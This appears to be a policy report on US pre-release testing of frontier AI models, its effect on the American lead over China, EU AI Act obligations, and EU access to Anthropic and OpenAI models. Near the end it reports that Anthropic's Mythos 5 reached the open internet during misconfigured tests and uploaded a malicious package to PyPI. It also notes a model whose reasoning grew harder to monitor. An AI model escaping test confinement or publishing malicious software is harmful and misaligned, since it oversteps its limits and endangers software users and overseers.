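CAISI has about $15 million this year, including part of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, according to Transformer. Its British counterpart has more than three times the staff. CAISI's staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But thorough testing also takes a lot of computing. Ten attempts at the simulated network, at up to 100 million tokens each, can use a billion tokens for a single model. Leading developers together release about two models a month, so CAISI probably has to choose between testing a few models well and testing all of them quickly.

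It has also lacked steady leadership. Axios reported that Chris Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head.

CISA, which helped set up the classified process, has lost roughly 1,000 people, about a third of its workforce, since Trump took office, according to SecurityWeek. The Brennan Center adds that nearly all of CISA's senior career officials have left, and that the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by a further $700 million. CISA is still far larger than CAISI, with a budget in the billions, but most of that pays for protecting networks and infrastructure. The same staff would have to help hospitals and utilities fix any flaws the new models uncover.

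The NSA is probably the best equipped of the three. It has secure facilities, long experience of attacking and defending networks, and a unit for this field, the Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). Its budget and staff numbers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how many people it has assigned to testing models. Its expertise is mainly in hacking, which doesn't help much with biology or with agents that escape human control.

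More money for CAISI would help, but Congress has offered little so far. The AI Security and Innovation Act would raise CAISI's funding to $20 million and write its duties into law. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million. Neither would require anyone to act on the test results. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the Commerce Department restricted the model in June, but according to Transformer, CAISI's work had little influence on that decision.

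## Does testing protect the American lead in AI?

Testing probably neither helps nor hurts the American lead much. Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind, so a 30-day delay could use up some of that lead but not most of it. The best-supported benefit is that early access to models helps defenders fix software, which improves security directly but helps the American lead only indirectly. Many of the stronger claims on both sides are predictions.

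### Two orders with the same aim

Executive Order 14409 opens by crediting American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to a refusal to stifle innovation with regulation. It then promises a cybersecurity effort that "enhances both our national security and our global AI dominance", according to the Federal Register. The order doesn't define dominance or mention China by name. Dominance could mean having the best model, the most customers or the best-equipped government, and testing could affect each differently.

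President Trump had used the same phrase in a December 2025 order on state AI laws, published in the Federal Register (2025). The order sought "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome" national policy. It created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and directed officials to deny some broadband funding to states with onerous ones. Trump reasoned that companies need freedom from cumbersome regulation to win the race, and that 50 sets of rules are especially hard on start-ups.

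The two orders are formally compatible, because the December order targets binding state rules and the June order sets up a voluntary federal scheme. But in the December order, the government's main role in helping the US lead in AI was to remove obstacles. The June order added examining models before release.

In public, Trump still mostly makes the December argument. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down or face regulation, he replied that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026). He accepted that there could be guardrails but blamed unnamed "negative forces" for the warnings about AI. The day before, Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development so that safety work could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed. *Why Trump will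 not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Trump and his allies regard such concerns as overblown or self-serving.

### How testing could help

The companies that received Mythos in April reportedly found thousands of vulnerabilities, so defenders can make use of a head start. But Anthropic arranged that head start itself, two months before the June order, so their success is better evidence for releasing models in stages than for government testing.

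The claim that better security would lengthen the American lead is more speculative. Well-defended companies lose less to attackers, and a disaster involving an American model might bring much harsher rules than a 30-day test. Garekar thinks major safety legislation is unlikely before a serious incident. If so, preventing an incident would also spare developers new laws. This is plausible, but it would be very hard to show that testing had prevented an incident.

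The order also aims to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but the tests add little protection. The safeguards in section 3 mostly guard against the risks of giving the government access. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers. This probably doesn't cover a rival who copies a model by distillation.

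Limiting a release to trusted partners may do more to prevent copying. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that Anthropic has accused Moonshot AI and other Chinese companies of using millions of exchanges with American models as training data. Copying on that scale is much harder when only about 20 vetted organisations can use a model, but this protection ends when the developer opens the model to the public.

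Testing might also lead the public and foreign buyers to trust American models more, but buyers currently can't see the results or find out which models officials have examined. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), twenty-eight organisations predicted to Trump that a confidential process would probably reduce public trust in the administration, and that more open discussion would help it maintain the lead over China.

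Finally, tests of American models give some warning of the abilities everyone else will soon have. If openly published models trail by four months, a hacking ability that testers find in January could be free to download by May. More than three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, UK AISI and CAISI found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, still well below Mythos Preview's 57 percent. Defenders had more than three months to prepare, but only those who knew which abilities to expect could use that time well.

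### How testing could hurt

The public has already had to wait 13 days longer than OpenAI's first partners for GPT-5.6. In the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, Ramkumar (2026) writes that OpenAI delayed its latest tools while the administration completed its framework, which is probably the same delay. It resulted from an informal request made before the rules were ready, so the case is better evidence about the effects of uncertainty than about the effects of a test with a fixed deadline.

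Officials could also use testing as leverage, according to *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), written for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. If a company can't sell a model until officials approve it, the officials can demand concessions. They might first demand protection against cyberweapons, but a later administration might ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. Loesel cites the precedent of China, which began requiring internet platforms to register their algorithms in 2022 and added security assessments for AI services in 2023. Chinese regulators then started withholding approval until a model's answers were ideologically acceptable, which turned registration into licensing.

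In May, Loesel criticized a reported plan for something close to mandatory sign-off. He preferred voluntary testing by CAISI, with companies sharing their most advanced models a few weeks before launch. The signed order is closer to his preference than to that plan, except that it gives the NSA the leading role. His concern about leverage has since gained some support, because Anthropic made promises to the government while export controls kept its models off the market. His claim that such a checkpoint will "inevitably" become a tool of political power is still a prediction. No demand to change a model's political answers has come to light in connection with the tests.

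Customers abroad may also turn to Chinese models. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the geopolitical risk firm Stratfor, warned in June that limits on releases and exports could slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell their models overseas. Buyers already have other reasons to switch. Kimi K3 cost 40 percent less than Anthropic's Opus 4.8, according to Axios, and companies can run it on their own systems. But Chinese models aren't always cheaper. Across seven benchmarks, NIST found that DeepSeek V4 cost anywhere from 53 percent less to 41 percent more than the small American model GPT-5.4 mini.

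The June export controls probably worried foreign buyers more than the testing did, because they caused Anthropic to cut off every user without notice. Customers who run a model on their own computers don't face that risk. The number of customers who have switched for this reason is unknown.

### Thirty days against the gap

Trump said in May that the United States had "a very substantial lead on AI" (Mitchell, 2026, *Why Trump Delayed an Executive Order to Protect America From Cyber Threats*). Researchers usually measure that lead as the number of months since the best American models were as capable as the best Chinese models are now.

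Epoch AI, a research group, used an index combining many benchmarks to find that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For 2026, it found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, trailed closed ones by an average of four months. A Mozilla report in September also put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, about equal overall to an American model from the previous December. More recently, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months.

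Suppose that testing delays every American release by a full 30 days and has no effect on Chinese developers. With a seven-month gap, or about 213 days, the delay would use up 30/213 of the lead, or 14 percent. The same calculation for the other estimates, and for the 90 days in the rejected draft, gives these figures:

| Estimate | Gap in months | Share lost to a 30-day delay | Share lost to a 90-day delay |
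|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models in 2026 | 4 | 25% | 74% |
| CAISI, GLM-5.2 | 6 | 16% | 49% |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models since 2023 | 7 | 14% | 42% |
| NIST, DeepSeek V4 | 8 | 12% | 37% |
| Ahmed, possible future gap | 9 | 11% | 33% |

A 90-day testing window could have used up between a third and three-quarters of the American lead, so David Sacks and others who feared it had a reasonable argument. Their argument is much weaker against a 30-day window, which is shorter than the difference between the lowest and highest estimates of the lead.

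Even the 30-day figures are probably too high, because developers can prepare for launch while officials test, and many releases will need less than the maximum time. If every model comes out 30 days late while developers keep working on the next one, the American lead shrinks by 30 days in total, not 30 days per model. It would keep shrinking only if the delays also slowed development, for example by reducing the revenue that pays for computing.

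If testing slowed American developers, Chinese developers might slow down too. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down. They distinguish capabilities that Chinese developers build themselves from those they get from the United States through distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. If half of Chinese progress depended on copying released American models, a 30-day delay would shorten the American lead by about 15 days. The figure of half is only an illustration, and the real share is unknown.

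Estimates in months are also rough. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained about 14 index points a year since September 2024, so a 30-day delay amounts to about 1.2 points. That is about 14 percent of the 8-point gap between open and closed models, but 25 percent of the same gap measured in months. The two percentages would match only if the leading models had been improving by about 24 points a year. The pace may have risen in 2026, but the estimate also depends on the method. The blogger scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that models arrive in jumps and seldom have matching scores, so analysts must choose whether to compare a model with the next better rival, compare it with the next worse one, or fit smooth lines through the data.

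The size of the lead also depends on the task. Axios declared America's commanding lead "gone" in July after Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at building the visible parts of websites. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in their simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. A company selling website tools might lose customers during a 30-day wait even while the United States had a comfortable lead in hacking.

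Computing power probably matters much more to the American lead than testing does. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Anthropic argues that Chinese labs have stayed close by distilling American models and exploiting loopholes in export controls. Anthropic would gain commercially from tighter rules on both, but if it is even partly right, preventing copying would protect the lead better than shortening a test by two weeks. This is the best argument that better security also protects the American lead, but it supports guarding models and chips more than it supports pre-release testing.

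### Chinese and openly published models

The scheme covers only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Ramkumar's sources. They expected it to affect OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but perhaps not Meta or Musk's SpaceX. Officials also told companies that Chinese open-weight models would not need testing, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in *硅谷被告知，中国开放权重模型将无需接受美方安全测试* (2026) by the Chinese news site 观察者网.

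Amodei wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, but nearly the whole American technology industry, including Nvidia, opposed him. Twenty-five companies and institutions, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta, signed a letter asking policymakers not to restrict open-weight models prematurely. Anthropic, Google and xAI didn't sign. These positions fit the companies' commercial interests, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models and Anthropic sells a closed alternative.

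National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross also wants to support American open-source AI, and says formal regulation would be out of date within 48 hours of being finished. The exemption serves the aim of American leadership more than it serves security, because it lets American developers publish open models to compete with Chinese ones without waiting for a test.

The US government has no obvious way to make a Chinese company submit a model for testing. It could restrict untested Chinese models in the United States, but Axios points out that this might protect American companies there while they lose users abroad. CAISI can still examine Chinese models, as it did with Kimi K3, but officials lose the chance to give defenders early access.

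This gap in coverage is tolerable for now because the strongest hacking models are American. With a four-month lead, officials can test a model for 30 days and still leave defenders about three months to use it before an open model catches up. If a Chinese developer published an equally capable model first, testing would keep the American model from defenders while attackers could already use the Chinese one. The scheme therefore depends on the lead it is supposed to protect, and officials would need to shorten or waive the test if that lead disappeared.

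### Do secret rules favour large companies?

The coalition that wrote to Trump in September included conservative groups such as Americans for Prosperity as well as the progressive Public Citizen. In its letter, it warned that showing the framework only to the largest companies could entrench their models and let them shape the rules for their own benefit. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that officials generally left smaller and open-source companies out of their discussions. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) likewise argues that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules. However, several smaller companies reportedly attended the August briefing.

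At present, testing applies mainly to large companies. A start-up with a modest model doesn't need to wait 30 days, and a developer of open models is exempt. The secrecy of the rules matters most for a company whose next closed model might cross the threshold. OpenAI has read the rules and can plan its launch around them, but a smaller rival may not know what officials will ask for. An unexpected month without sales could also be much more serious for the smaller company if it has only one product.

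Large developers may also benefit if they can propose their own customers as trusted partners, because a hospital or bank that wants early access to a new model would then have a reason to buy from them. 观察者网 reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has suggested an independent AI regulator, modelled on the body through which American brokerages regulate themselves, that would give companies a large say in safety reviews. Such a body could give the leading companies still more control over the rules unless smaller developers had real influence in it.

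The unequal access to information is well documented, but the harm to competition is still a prediction. No smaller developer is publicly known to have lost customers or delayed a model because it hadn't seen the framework. The December order cited concern about the cost to start-ups of complying with 50 sets of state rules, but those rules are public, unlike the federal framework. Publishing the federal procedures would remove much of the large companies' advantage.

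## What does EU law require of frontier models?

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable AI models to test them for serious risks, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Developers do the testing themselves or hire someone to do it, and they don't need approval to launch. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines and, in the worst cases, by taking a model off the market.

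The Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. As a rough guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, images or video. Developers of these models generally have to keep technical documentation, explain the model to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter rules apply to models with systemic risk.

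### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its consolidated text of Article 51 sets out two ways a model can be classified as posing systemic risk.

A model is usually classed as posing systemic risk because it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this if training took more than 10^25 operations in total. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts who advise on enforcement. The Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive, so designation could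 cover small models that work as capable agents.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, for example because it is much less capable than its training suggests. If the Commission rejects the argument, the stricter duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold. If the Commission has designated a model, its developer can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new reasons. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk, whereas the American threshold for covered models is classified.

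### Estimating the training operations

A common formula estimates the operations needed to train a model:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The parameters are essentially the model's weights. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the estimate is:

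6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is 3.6 times the EU threshold. The model would cross it after about 4.2 trillion tokens, or 28 percent of the way through training. Because the developer plans the training run in advance, the two-week period could begin months before launch.

The table applies the formula to models of different sizes, all trained on 15 trillion tokens. The last column uses the general threshold from President Biden's 2023 order.

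| Parameters | Estimated operations | Above the EU's 10^25? | Above Biden's 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 7.2 × 10^23 | No | No |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 2 trillion | 1.8 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The formula is only approximate. Some models use a fraction of their parameters for each token, which lowers the total compute, while further training after the main run raises it. The EU threshold also has the same main weakness as Biden's. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on a larger model's answers could be very capable and still fall below it. The Commission could designate such a model, but only if it knew about it.

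The threshold will also apply to more developers as computing gets cheaper. In 2024, the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* put the cost of training a model at the threshold in the tens of millions of euros. The Act requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology.

### The duties in Article 55

Developers of models with systemic risk have four further duties under Article 55:

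1. Evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes adversarial testing, or red-teaming.
2. Assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, these include risks that stem from the model's development.
3. Keep track of serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay.
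4. Protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against theft and misuse.

According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), the Act requires developers to evaluate a model before first placing it on the market, but they can either test it internally or use independent outside testers.

The Act exempts open-source developers from some of its basic documentation rules, unless their model carries systemic risk. The American framework, by contrast, exempts open-weight models for now. Companies that modify someone else's model rarely take on the original developer's duties, because the Commission's guidelines apply those duties only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

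### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 doesn't specify which tests to run or how much risk is acceptable. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, gives more detail. Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code or by persuading the Commission that other methods are adequate. Its safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was among the nine experts who led the work on it, according to *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

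The chapter names four risks that signatories always have to assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over AI
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

The American order covers only cyberattacks. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) also mentions threats to fundamental rights.

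For each risk, a developer investigates how the model could cause harm, runs evaluations, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it has set itself. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer has to add protections. Examples in ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) include filtering the training data and releasing the model in stages. Developers also have to guard unreleased models against hackers and their own staff.

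The developer records all this in a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office before placing the model on the market. The Code lets a developer acting in good faith send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days later. The AI Office doesn't have to approve either version, and may not have finished reading the report when the model reaches the market.

Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, describes two exemptions. One applies if the developer can show that its model is "similarly safe" to another that already complies with the Code. Developers should find it hard to use this exemption for a model well ahead of its predecessors, because the comparison depends partly on similar benchmark scores. The other applies if the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. It could matter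 more in practice, since few people can test frontier models well.

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting incidents. The law firm BCLP lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Elon Musk's AI company signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta hasn't signed, but the Act still binds it. Christoph notes that companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information, and that the Commission has promised signatories more trust.

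### What the Commission can demand

The Commission has powers of increasing severity. Under Article 91, it can require a developer to hand over documents and any other information it needs to check compliance, but it must give its reasons and a deadline.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the documents aren't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can also appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

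The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission ask for access to the model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, up to the level that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. On paper, this gives European evaluators everything they would need for the "white-box" testing described earlier, without having to negotiate for it.

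Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to make changes, restrict a model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. The article uses the word "request", but the Commission can fine a developer that doesn't comply. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a risk, the Commission can make them binding instead of taking further action.

Article 93 is drafted a little oddly. It lets the Commission demand compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover all general-purpose models, but doesn't mention Article 55. The Commission apparently has to evaluate a model and find a "serious and substantiated concern" before it can order the developer to reduce a systemic risk. This requirement could slow the Commission down in a dispute about safety, although it can still restrict a model where "necessary and appropriate".

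The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, the maximum would exceed €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 percent or €7.5 million for refusing to provide information or access, but Article 101 applies the 3 percent limit to those failures too. Before imposing a fine, the Commission gives the developer at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

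The European Commission plans to start with "technical compliance dialogues", which it calls its first tool of choice, rather than fines, and to use its formal powers where those dialogues aren't enough. It still moved fairly quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Christoph compares this with the early enforcement of the EU's Digital Services Act, when the Commission opened cases against large platforms within months but imposed no fines in the first year.

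### Can the Commission test a model before release?

EU law is much less clear than some reports suggest about whether the Commission can evaluate models before release. For example, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) says that it can.

Article 92 doesn't specify when the Commission may evaluate a model. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out. The Act's scope has a similar exclusion. If a model still in development isn't legally a general-purpose model, the Commission has no obvious right to demand access to it.

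There are also arguments that the Commission can act before a model's release. The duty to notify can begin before a model exists, and the duty to reduce risks extends to its development. It would be strange if the Act created these early duties but left the Commission unable to check them until release. The implementing regulation also allows urgent interim measures, including "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market". The Commission needs only preliminary evidence of an infringement to use them, but there must also be a risk of serious damage.

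That clause offers less support than it appears to. It lets the Commission block a model in an emergency, which is different from inspecting every model in advance. It could also apply to a model already on sale, since each further supply counts as making the model available. An implementing regulation also cannot extend the Act it implements.

When the Commission can evaluate a model probably depends on when the developer places it on the market. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens when the model first becomes available in the EU by any means, including through another company's product. If a developer gave a model to a few European partners in May and to the public in June, the Commission could probably evaluate it from May. If all the early partners were American, it would probably have to wait until June. Internal use also counts if it is essential to providing a product or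 service to others, so a developer that runs its paid service with an unreleased model might already have placed that model on the market.

The Commission probably has a reasonable case for examining a finished model about to launch in Europe, and a weak one for examining a model in training. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it already matters in the AI Office's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic, where lawyers argue that the research exemption excludes testing from the Act.

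Even if the Commission has this power, developers don't have to wait for it to act. A developer that has tested its model, reduced the risks and filed its report can launch the same day. But it has good reason to answer the AI Office's questions before launch, because the Commission could restrict the model soon afterwards.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, took effect in July 2026. Its best-known change delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those used in sensitive areas such as hiring, policing and medical devices. Even a simple program that screens job applications can be high-risk. This category is separate from models with systemic risk, which can include a frontier model whatever people use it for.

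| Rules | Effect of the Omnibus |
|---|---|
| High-risk systems in sensitive areas | Delayed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | Delayed to 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | Existing systems had until 2 December 2026 |
| Systems that generate non-consensual sexual content or child abuse material | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | Not delayed |
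| The Commission's powers over those models | Began on 2 August 2026 as planned |

Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the dates for high-risk systems and the ban. The law firm WSGR confirms that the delay did not affect the powers over general-purpose models. Developers of models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, a deadline that was not part of the Omnibus.

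The Omnibus also made the AI Office responsible for supervising AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model, as well as AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. This spares companies from dealing with 27 national regulators, but it takes up staff time that the office could spend on frontier models.

### Is compliance too expensive?

Testing, documentation and outside evaluators all cost money, and the cost matters most to developers just above the threshold. If compliance cost a hypothetical €2 million per model, it would add 4 percent to the cost of a €50 million training run but only 0.2 percent to that of a €1 billion run. Any fixed cost has the same effect, and it could discourage a smaller European company from building a larger model while barely affecting OpenAI or Google.

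The cost of these rules falls on few companies, and they have to spend heavily on training anyway. The leading developers already test their models for dangerous capabilities, so part of the cost isn't new. The exemption for similarly safe models also reduces the cost of outside evaluation for developers well behind the frontier. These are good answers to concerns about cost for now, but they will become weaker if training gets much cheaper and the Commission leaves the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations.

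Delaying a launch could cost a developer more than the tests. The Act sets no waiting period, but a developer that gives outside evaluators the 20 business days the Code considers appropriate may have to launch later. The length of the delay depends on whether the developer can run these tests alongside its other preparations.

### Does the AI Office have enough staff?

Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit responsible for evaluations had 36 people. A Commission official told Soares that the whole office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The 36-person figure probably refers to the safety team at a slightly different date.

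The safety team has 38 people, and leading developers release roughly 24 models a year. If the team did nothing but test, it would have about 1.6 person-years per model, enough for a serious evaluation. But it cannot realistically test every model thoroughly, because it also has to read reports, follow up incidents and answer developers' questions.

The office may not need to test them all. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that supports strong enforcement, told Soares that the office should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. It can also call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. Christoph cites a Pour Demain report that recommended having at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose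 models by 2030.

Outside experts can only partly make up for the shortage. Christoph points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. Many of the best candidates have probably worked for the developers, and the implementing regulation requires the Commission to consider any contracts experts have had with developers over at least the previous 12 months. The Commission will have fewer experts to choose from if it applies this rule strictly, but the evaluations may look less independent if it doesn't.

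### Do companies set their own standards?

The Act requires developers to evaluate their models, but they still decide much of what counts as a good evaluation or an acceptable risk. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the AI Office is enforcing the law using definitions it barely controls and can't easily compare.

One of her examples comes from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When the model refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This is cautious because it is more likely to overstate a danger than to miss one. But another developer could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for an equally capable model. In another example, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor but released the model anyway, treating its good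 behaviour in general as the main safeguard. Better tests might show how much harder monitoring had become, but someone would still have to decide what level of difficulty is acceptable.

Martino Lena proposes a public list of the points at which developers have to make judgments. Each developer would record what it decided at each point and why, and the AI Office could then compare companies and question the outliers. She doesn't want regulators to set the standards because the technology changes too fast.

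Defenders of the present system can reply that developers know their models best and that the Code already makes them justify their criteria. The AI Office can also run its own tests if it doubts a company's results, which is a useful check, but a small team can do this for only a few models a year. Martino Lena's list would make the developers' own reports easier to compare, which would help the office choose which models to test. The office would still have to decide how much risk to accept, because neither the list nor the Act sets a limit.

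## How have EU authorities obtained access to American models?

EU authorities negotiated access to two American frontier models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing both by September 2026. The European Commission has used its new powers under the AI Act to demand information from developers, but it has not announced that it has compelled any developer to provide a model.

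### Five months of waiting for Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model mainly to American companies, and no EU body received it. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority able to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. By 11 May, the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access. It isn't clear whether the Commission had formally asked for it. When a Bloomberg journalist asked the Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, he avoided answering.

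The European Parliament was more impatient. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that in May, 30 members from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. They warned that EU cybersecurity rules weren't ready for the new hacking tools and wanted ENISA to have access. Parliament's internal market committee also invited Anthropic to a hearing on 6 May, but the company declined, citing short notice.

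LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the officials who did attend were calmer. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, confirmed that talks with Anthropic had not produced access, and reminded members that the company would come under her office's powers in August. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that frontier AI was "not security's doomsday" and that companies were already using less capable models to fix their own software.

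*Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) reports that the US government opposed wider access on security grounds, which partly explains the EU's exclusion. Stéphanie Yon-Courtin, a French member of the European Parliament, said that if Washington was limiting the EU's access, this raised a fundamental issue for Europe's digital sovereignty. But the White House had asked Anthropic in April not to extend access to more organisations in general, and there is no evidence that it singled out the EU. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, said Anthropic may also have wanted only the best outside testers, with little risk of leaks and little bureaucracy, and the AI Office was still "an unknown quantity".

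At the end of May, Anthropic changed course and told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, through which selected organisations were already using Mythos, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). The two sides still had to agree on how ENISA would keep the model secure. According to Pisonero Hernández's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source close to the talks said the priority was a framework for "secure access", and an ENISA source stressed that access was not yet confirmed. The caution was reasonable, since anyone who stole ENISA's login details would gain a powerful hacking tool.

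The American export controls then applied from 12 to 30 June. After they ended, Anthropic was still consulting American officials about which further partners could have Mythos 5. ENISA received the model around early September. The day before the Commission confirmed this, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models, including Mythos 5, had reached the open internet during badly configured tests. Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software.

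### OpenAI's two rounds

In May, OpenAI volunteered to give the Commission access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. George Osborne, the former British chancellor who leads the company's dealings with governments, made the offer in writing. He said that OpenAI was also contacting member states, so that European institutions, utilities and other infrastructure would be "properly defended". The offer was part of the company's EU Cyber Action Plan, which also included security briefings from its engineers.

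Schaefer says OpenAI had already shared the model with EU authorities by 12 May. But at the time, Regnier welcomed OpenAI's "intent" to give access and said the Commission had not decided who would receive it. He named ENISA, the AI Office and DG Connect (the Commission department that includes the AI Office) as candidates. It is unclear which of them, if any, later used GPT-5.5-Cyber.

The second round was faster. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with a warning about its hacking abilities, and ENISA had access within about a week. As in the first round, no EU body examined the model before its first outside users received it.

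### Why one took months and the other a week

Some reports exaggerate the difference between Mythos and Astra by contrasting five months for Mythos with one week for Astra. The five months start with Mythos Preview, but ENISA eventually received Mythos 5, which Anthropic didn't release until June.

| Starting point | Time until ENISA had access |
|---|---|
| Anthropic announces Mythos Preview, 7 April | About 5 months |
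| Anthropic offers ENISA access, end of May | More than 3 months |
| Anthropic releases Mythos 5 to partners, 9 June | About 3 months |
| American export controls end, 30 June | More than 2 months |
| OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, 3 September | About 1 week |

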